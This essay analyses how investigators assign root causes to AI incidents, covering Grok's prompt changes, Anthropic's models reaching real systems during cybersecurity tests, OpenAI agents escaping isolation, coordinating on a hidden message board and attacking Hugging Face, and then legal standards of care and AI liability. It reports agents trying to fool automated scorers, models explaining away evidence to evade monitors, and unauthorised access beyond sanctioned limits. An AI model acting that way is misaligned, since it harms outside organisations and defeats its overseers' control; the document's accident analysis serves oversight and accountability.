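Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in medicine and other risky work, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a serious accident in a well-defended system needs several failures at once, none of which is enough alone. Removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so showing that it would not have happened without a particular failure does not make that failure the single cause.

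David Woods, an engineer who often wrote with Cook, explained why people still pick a single cause. They tell what he and Cook called a "first story", in which somebody makes an obvious mistake. The mistake looks obvious because we now know which of that day's many choices led to harm. Woods wanted investigators to go on to find out why the choice had seemed normal and what had allowed it to do damage.

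Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argued that investigators construct causes more than they find them, because they can always ask "why?" once more. They have to stop somewhere, and they call that point the root cause. For example, a setting was wrong because an engineer misread an instruction, the engineer misread it because two companies had never agreed who would check it, and they had never agreed because both were in a hurry.

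Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen guide what they look for. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". After an AI incident, a security team will tend to find weak points in the network, and a team that trains models will tend to find faults in the training.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of dangerous capabilities a year. In 2% of them, somebody leaves the internet connection open by mistake. Nobody monitors 80% of the tests while they run. When the connection is open and nobody is watching, the model damages an outside system 10% of the time. If the mistakes are equally common in monitored and unmonitored tests, and monitoring always stops the damage, the developer should expect this many incidents a year:

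1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 1.6

After an incident, an investigator will probably blame the open connection, because it was unusual and the lack of monitoring was routine. But monitoring would have prevented the incident just as surely. Halving the mistakes would reduce expected incidents to 0.8 a year, while monitoring 95% of the tests would reduce them to 0.1.

The developer could also have worked out beforehand that about 20 tests a year would have an open connection. It could not have known which ones, but it decided to run most of them with no safeguard other than the setting. A reviewer can criticise that decision without relying on the outcome.

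### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said on X that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message. xAI said the change, which instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies.

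xAI called the prompt change "unauthorized", which puts the blame on one person, but its remedies suggest that gaps in review and monitoring also contributed. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised new checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

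xAI had also had a warning about permissions. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Perhaps xAI tightened its review after that and someone got round the stricter version in May. Otherwise, the company had known for three months that one person could rewrite the instructions of a public chatbot, and the "unauthorized" change was partly its own fault.

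On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and said the root cause was an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. It described the update as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the update had revived old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

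xAI blamed old code, but its own people had written the instructions and put the update on a live public account. Testing the updated bot on a few extremist posts would probably have exposed the problem. Because the problem lasted 16 hours, a reviewer should also ask what happened to the monitoring team xAI promised in May. On 6 July, xAI had deliberately added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and it removed the line on the day of the scandal. The line may have contributed little, but a reviewer who considers only the old code won't ask about it.

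### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were attempting exercises that required them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's prompts told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

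"Misconfiguration" soon became the standard explanation. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic blamed misconfigured third-party environments. The OECD's AI-generated incident database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), gives the same cause.

Anthropic's own account was fuller than these summaries. It wrote that "many factors contributed" and named several:

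- More careful checks of every route to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem.
- So would monitoring the logs while the tests ran.
- Both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.
- The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the data.

The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

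Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet, and that its public safeguards would have blocked the models' actions. It later added that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. All three claims can be true, as we would expect from Cook's argument. Yet Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model behaves.

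#### What Anthropic added on 31 August

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the company's own decisions. Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its company-wide effort to improve security since April had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

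Anthropic also described time pressure in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings that turned out to be right. Some faulty environments reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic suspected this had contributed to the incidents. It now also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

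The new rules require testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may do, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. The old arrangement lacked these requirements.

In the same post, Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, since they took place in a third party's environment. That is fair if "internal security" means the protection of Anthropic's own computers. But Anthropic chose to have another company run these tests and could have insisted on checks beforehand.

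On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which withdrew part of its July explanation. In July it had argued that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. Researchers then replayed parts of the tests with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger signs that the internet was real, until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. It searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

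Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had meanwhile asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic of such an incident, whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs (Casar, 2026). The answers would help a reviewer decide whether Anthropic had ignored a warning or merely failed to look. Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, which was not yet known, went undetected for about seven months.

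#### A test with nothing misconfigured

Another test shows that "misconfiguration" is an incomplete explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network, but it deliberately gave the model internet access, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

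Closing the connection would have prevented the harm in both sets of tests. But AISI chose to have it open, so a reviewer who attributes Anthropic's incidents to a mistaken setting can't blame a similar mistake at AISI. The reviewer has to ask whether it was sensible to test this model with a live connection.

The choice of model mattered too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI test from one point in a transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Replays from a single point can't show how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, but the difference is too large for the test environment alone to explain.

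Kumari also mentions an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model among several that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Attributing such an incident to a misconfigured environment would leave out the access controls and the question of who decided what the model could reach.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published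 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| Contributing factor | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks | The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% were impossible |
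| Long runs | Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board | Some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days |
| Number of agents | Not among the main factors it lists | OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once |
| Influence between agents | Agents adopted goals from one another | Agents may have taken requests from others as instructions |
| Training | It had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication | Outside the agreed scope |
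| Safeguards and monitoring | Protections used in public products did not cover these tests | Outside the agreed scope |
| Response to warnings | Staff did not escalate early signs effectively | Outside the agreed scope |

Both reports list impossible tasks, long runs and the agents' influence on one another as causes. OpenAI set the dates the outside researchers could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the benchmark contributed. The three gaps in the right-hand column therefore do not show that the researchers thought those factors unimportant. This illustrates Hollnagel's point, except that here the company under investigation helped decide what the investigators would look for.

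The researchers also had only six days on site and could not run the model that drove most of the attack. They took no payment, and judged that they had disclosed any redactions by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for much more access in future investigations, including interviews with staff and searches of training data.

The reports also differ about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report said they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's summary describes this too, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would have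 done little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

#### The warnings before the attack

The most important evidence for judging OpenAI is about early warnings, and it comes only from the company. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

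A week later, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. On-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the response in early July had not known about it.

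OpenAI described these lapses differently in its two documents. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". OpenAI admits a fault only in the second wording. The summary's timeline also skips from 26 June to 4 July and leaves out the advice to let the test continue.

Hindsight may make the June alert look clearer than it was, as it may with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But nobody had to guess what the alert meant, because the staff had already identified the message board.

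OpenAI also knew that persistent models could be a problem. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, it reported pausing internal access to another model after the model got round restrictions during long tasks. It had restored limited access several weeks before publishing, so it had learned of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the chosen cause changes the verdict

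The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software. If those flaws were the cause, OpenAI was mostly unlucky, since an ordinary test might not have found them. If the cause was the advice to keep the test running on 27 June, the fault seems to lie with whoever was on call. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test, so the staff probably didn't have clear rules. If the impossible tasks were the cause, attention shifts to the people who wrote the benchmark.

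A critic could instead blame OpenAI's management for deciding to test powerful models without their usual safeguards, but that account is also too simple. Developers run such tests to find out what a model can do before they decide how to release it. OpenAI could have run the tests and monitored them, since it already monitored other internal work.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July deserves the most criticism, and an account that names only the software flaw leaves it out. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, and some of its staff knew that the agents were communicating. It had repaired particular weaknesses without establishing why the agents kept looking for them. Asking the on-call staff what they had found in June would have taken almost no effort and could well have changed the decision.

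Naming a single cause for Anthropic's incidents also leaves out part of what happened. Blaming Irregular leaves out Anthropic's decision to rely on a partner's configuration, and blaming the configuration leaves out how the models behaved once they were online. Blaming only Anthropic's decision to run the tests would leave out both.

A list of several causes can also work as an excuse, by making an event seem less likely than it was. OpenAI called the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The first two were present from the start. OpenAI's own results would have shown that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and OpenAI had decided how long the agents could run. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 10% chance of occurring, all three would coincide in only one test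 in 1,000. With the first two already present, the chance would be 10%, and staff had already seen agents exchange messages in May.

### In defence of naming one cause

Engineers often need a single cause to act on, because they have to stop a problem before anyone can write a full account of it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and was right not to wait for an explanation of why its models had misbehaved. But engineers who know enough to shut something off may not know enough to restart it safely. OpenAI's repairs in early July dealt with the immediate problem, and the agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

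It would also be a mistake to list every factor as equally important, because some matter more than others and investigators can sometimes measure by how much. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software from its public product could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

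A factor can be important without being anyone's fault. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and the attack would have gone differently without those flaws, but that doesn't make Hugging Face responsible for OpenAI's test.

Hindsight can also affect estimates of what would have prevented an incident. OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a good reason to use the monitoring now, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's monitors would have caught in early July, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack and used what it had learned to improve its detection of this behaviour.

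Some monitors also work better than others. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But another type, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A finding of "lack of monitoring" is therefore useful only if the investigator specifies which monitor was missing.

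The most serious objection is that long lists dilute responsibility. If ten things contributed to a failure, the person responsible for any one of them can blame the other nine. Anthropic tried to avoid this by approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the engineering custom of reviewing failures without blaming individuals. That is a sensible way to get repairs made and encourage staff to speak openly, but outsiders can't learn from it which decisions were bad.

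A list of contributing factors dilutes responsibility less if it links each factor to a decision and records the date, who made the decision, what they knew and what the alternative would have required. "Monitoring did not cover the tests" could describe an oversight, a shortage of staff or a deliberate choice to save money, and a reviewer would judge each differently.

In September 2025, Anthropic attributed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three separate infrastructure faults (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). Each fault made some answers worse independently, rather than combining with the others to cause a single failure. Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. That admission is more useful than the list of faults for judging how the company was run, because better checks could have caught all three sooner.

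## What legal tests of care ask about a release

A court reviewing a release already knows that someone blames the release for harm. The kind of claim determines how the judge or jury may use that knowledge. In a negligence case, jurors are supposed to judge the developer by what it should have known before the harm. Some versions of product liability let them also consider dangers discovered later. When shareholders sue directors, courts mostly ignore the result and examine how the directors made the decision. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

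### Negligence and the Hand formula

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept him on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the loss an accident would cause (*L*). On his formula, the owner is at fault if

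*B* < *P* × *L*

This assumes the precaution would prevent the accident. If it only makes the accident less likely, *P* should be the reduction in probability, as in the earlier formula for staging a release.

Suppose a developer could spend another month testing a chatbot before launch. The delay would cost $3 million, including what users lose by waiting. The extra testing would catch a flaw that otherwise has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million (1% of $200 million), which is less than the cost of the delay, so it is reasonable to launch without the extra testing. The developer launches, the flaw causes the harm, and the victims sue.

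The jury now has to estimate *P*. Fischhoff's readers roughly doubled the odds of an outcome when they believed it had happened. If jurors do the same, they will put the probability at about 2% and the expected harm at about $4 million. The launch then looks negligent, although the developer's information and choices have not changed.

Doubling the odds changes the verdict only if the precaution would have cost between $2 million and $4 million. On either estimate, skipping a $50,000 test would have been negligent and skipping a $20 million test would have been reasonable. Hindsight bias therefore distorts verdicts most in close cases. OpenAI's failure to test its April 2025 update of GPT-4o for flattery was not a close case, because the test would have cost so little.

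Jurors seldom see the Hand formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and often nobody wrote down an estimate of *P*, the probability of harm, before the launch. Telling jurors to use only what the defendant knew may not help much. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors heard that instruction and still judged the city more harshly than the planners did.

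Jurors can also look at what other developers did, and this evidence has the advantage of predating the harm. But a developer cannot excuse itself just by showing that its rivals skipped the same test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug operators did not supply radios either, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

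### Foresight and hindsight in product liability

Product liability covers harm from defective products, including products with a dangerous design or without an adequate warning. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a foresight test for design defects in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) that is close to negligence in practice. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

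The law professors John Wade and Page Keeton proposed that jurors assume the maker knew of the danger, then decide whether a reasonable maker with that knowledge would have sold the product. In 1973 they differed about which knowledge to count, though lawyers often speak of a single Wade–Keeton test. Wade included only knowledge that existed when the maker sold the product. Keeton also included dangers discovered by the time of the trial, which makes his version the true hindsight test.

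Suppose a developer sells a model with a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. Two years later, researchers discover a way of phrasing requests that gets past every such filter, and the victim of an attack sues. Under the foresight test, the design is not defective if no reasonable developer could have anticipated the trick. Under Keeton's test, jurors assume the developer knew about the trick and decide whether it should still have sold the model with that filter.

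Even Keeton's test does not make the maker liable for every accident, because jurors assume the maker knew about the danger, not that it knew the particular accident would happen. Suppose experts now think the trick gave the model a 5% chance of causing a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so a better filter would have been worth $3 million but not $15 million. If jurors assumed the developer knew this attack would happen, they would compare the cost of the filter with the full $200 million, and almost any release that caused serious harm would count as defective.

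The best-known defence of the hindsight test is *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos makers argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the product. The court reasoned that makers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability encourages them to research hazards. It also thought juries would struggle to work out what scientists could have known decades earlier. That difficulty is greater for AI because the developer holds most of the records. The hindsight test may also work better for jurors who can't ignore what they have learned since the release, because it doesn't require them to set that knowledge aside.

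The main objection to liability for undiscoverable dangers is that nobody can guard against them. Such liability may discourage useful products without making them safer, and insurers can't sensibly price it. Calling the product "defective" also sounds like blame, even when the maker did everything it could.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, New Jersey's court went back to judging makers by the knowledge available when they sold the product. But it required the maker to prove that knowledge of the danger was not available then. This compromise would suit AI releases. It would judge developers by what could be known at release and put the burden of proof on them, because they hold the records. A developer that never looked for a danger would therefore find it hard to win.

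The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but a maker can usually escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The relevant period includes any time the product stays under the maker's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers can't rely only on what scientists knew on launch day.

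### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that a company's directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Shareholders who sue over a decision that went badly usually lose if they can't rebut this presumption, however much money the company lost.

Courts have two main reasons for this leniency. First, decisions are hard to judge in hindsight. In *Joy v. North* (1982), Judge Ralph Winter wrote that a reasoned decision may seem "a wild hunch viewed years later against a background of ...". A study by Strohmaier and colleagues supports his point, since the legal professionals in it judged directors more harshly after a bankruptcy. Second, shareholders chose to invest and can spread their money over many companies. They would lose out if directors turned down every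 promising but risky venture for fear of a lawsuit.

Directors who decide carelessly can still be held liable even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, although the price per share was well above the market price. They had not read the merger agreement or seen a proper valuation. A board that approved a model after reading the test results and questioning the staff who objected would be in a much stronger position than one that relied on a short presentation from the chief executive.

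Directors must also make some effort to find out about dangers central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the board of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI company could face a similar claim if they had no system for learning about dangerous test results.

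The rule would be too lenient as a general standard for releases, because much of the harm may fall on people who never invested in the company. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million, with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer expects that it would have to pay only $100 million of that. If we ignore other benefits, the expected values are:

- for the company: 50 − 0.10 × 100 = $40 million
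- for everyone together: 50 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −$50 million

Directors could follow a faultless process and still approve this release. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but Delaware law gives those people no right to sue over how directors weigh them. They can still sue the company for negligence or a defective product, because the business judgment rule does not protect it from those claims. A review panel could borrow the rule's focus on process, but it should also check whether the developer considered harm to people outside the company.

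### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes certain kinds of harm must pay for it even after taking every reasonable precaution. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. If courts applied it to an AI release, jurors would not have to estimate how likely the harm had been or decide whether the release was a mistake, so hindsight bias would distort fewer of their judgments. Jurors would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which is hard when an attacker also used other tools.

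Strict liability separates compensation from blame. The developer that reasonably skipped the $3 million test would have to pay its victims $200 million, but the payment would not imply that it had been careless. The public may still take any large payment as proof of carelessness, which is outcome bias if there is no other evidence.

A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes also has a reason to estimate the risk honestly. If the chance of the $200 million loss is 1%, its expected payment is $2 million, and it will skip the $3 million test. If the chance is 2%, its expected payment is $4 million, and it will run the test. These decisions match the Hand formula, but no jury has to estimate the probability afterwards.

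In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025) similarly argue that liability in general is "well-suited to conditions of uncertainty". They also consider it risky to give companies a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits, while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards.

The incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay. If the developer has only $50 million, a 1% chance of causing a $200 million loss costs it an expected $0.5 million instead of $2 million. Compulsory insurance could help, though Weil and colleagues regard it as a complement to liability, not a replacement. Strict liability can also be too harsh, because a developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

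### What the lawsuits over GPT-4o have decided

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include negligence and strict liability, for both defective design and failure to warn, according to the case summary in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under California law, OpenAI's knowledge matters differently to each claim:

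| Claim | What jurors consider |
|---|---|
| Negligence | What OpenAI knew or should have known |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Risks that were known, or that the best science of the time could have revealed |
| Strict liability for design | Whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits |

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court expressly allowed jurors to use hindsight to find a design defective if it contains "excessive preventable danger". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines' design claim relies on what an ordinary customer would expect. A verdict for them on that claim alone would not establish that OpenAI was careless when it launched GPT-4o.

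#### Allegations about the launch

The Raines' complaint alleges carelessness, claiming that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Plaintiffs in related cases also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" affected users' mental health, the National Law Review reports. OpenAI has filed papers disputing the Raines' claims, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary of the case.

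If the allegation about testing is true, it is better evidence against OpenAI than the death itself, because it concerns what the company did before the launch. But jurors would still need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether those tests would probably have exposed the danger. A dated test plan from early 2024 would help more than testimony from people who now know what happened.

OpenAI began rolling out the update that made its model overly flattering on 24 April 2025, after Adam Raine had died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI later admitted that it should have tested the update for sycophancy, but that admission is at most indirect evidence about the launch a year earlier.

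In a newer case, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly planned how she could come off her medication. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged nine months earlier that a version of GPT-4o had been too agreeable. That later knowledge could not make the 2024 launch careless, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI should have kept offering the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died. Nobody found her until the day after the withdrawal, so it cannot have been a response to her death, though it might look like an admission.

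Lawyers for Bowen's parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit but give less weight to guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write in the complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. For the Hand formula, this suggests that a firm limit was possible, but it doesn't show how likely the harm was. The burden would also include the help other users would lose if medication advice were banned. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

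#### Rulings so far

The court rulings have mostly concerned procedure. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a new judge took over the group. It made no finding about what OpenAI knew. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that, as of January, the court in *Raine* had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

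In April 2026 a federal judge let another suit continue, over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the case should not go ahead alongside a similar one in state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. That ruling has no bearing on whether OpenAI was careless.

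The most substantive early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about design and warnings proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq describes whether the chatbot was a product as still an open question. When deciding whether claims can proceed, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

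OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product, as it argued in October 2026 in suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, plaintiffs will have to rely more on negligence, and what OpenAI knew will matter more. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that would classify AI systems as products. But the bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), so their knowledge would still matter.

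The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of carelessness. By December 2026 the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and only people who say it harmed them sue. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages. A reviewer should not count them as eight independent assessments.

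Some suits concern what OpenAI knew about a particular user, not about a model. In June 2025 its systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that its public affairs team overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies public relations played any part. If the investigators did recommend alerting the police, they gave a warning before the shooting. Its strength as evidence would depend on how often such warnings were false alarms, as with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

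### What AI statutes fix in advance

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by setting duties before anyone knows how a release will turn out. A regulator can then check whether the developer did what the law required, without estimating how foreseeable a particular disaster was.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. These duties are based on assessed risk and apply even if no catastrophic incident has happened. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

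SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve harm that has already occurred, but one covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. The act also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is an ex ante standard, because a reasonable risk assessment does not become unlawful if it turns out to be wrong.

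The act does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a developer can obey it and still cause a disaster. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the act even if nobody is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties to publish a framework and assess risks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Regulators would have had to judge the release decision itself, and would have faced the same difficulty in judging probability as courts do in negligence cases. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the act closer to California's.

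CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as centred on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. By that description, the Illinois measure's main duty depends on assessed risk.

**The EU's AI Act** has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, and providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a number the developer can calculate before release. The duty to report serious incidents mainly covers harm that has occurred, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

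### Anthropic's proposed bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Tom's Hardware later wrote in *Frontier AI employees alarmed* that the bill "only kicks in" when 50 deaths or losses of $1 billion are "on the line". Readers could easily take this to mean that the law would apply only after a disaster.

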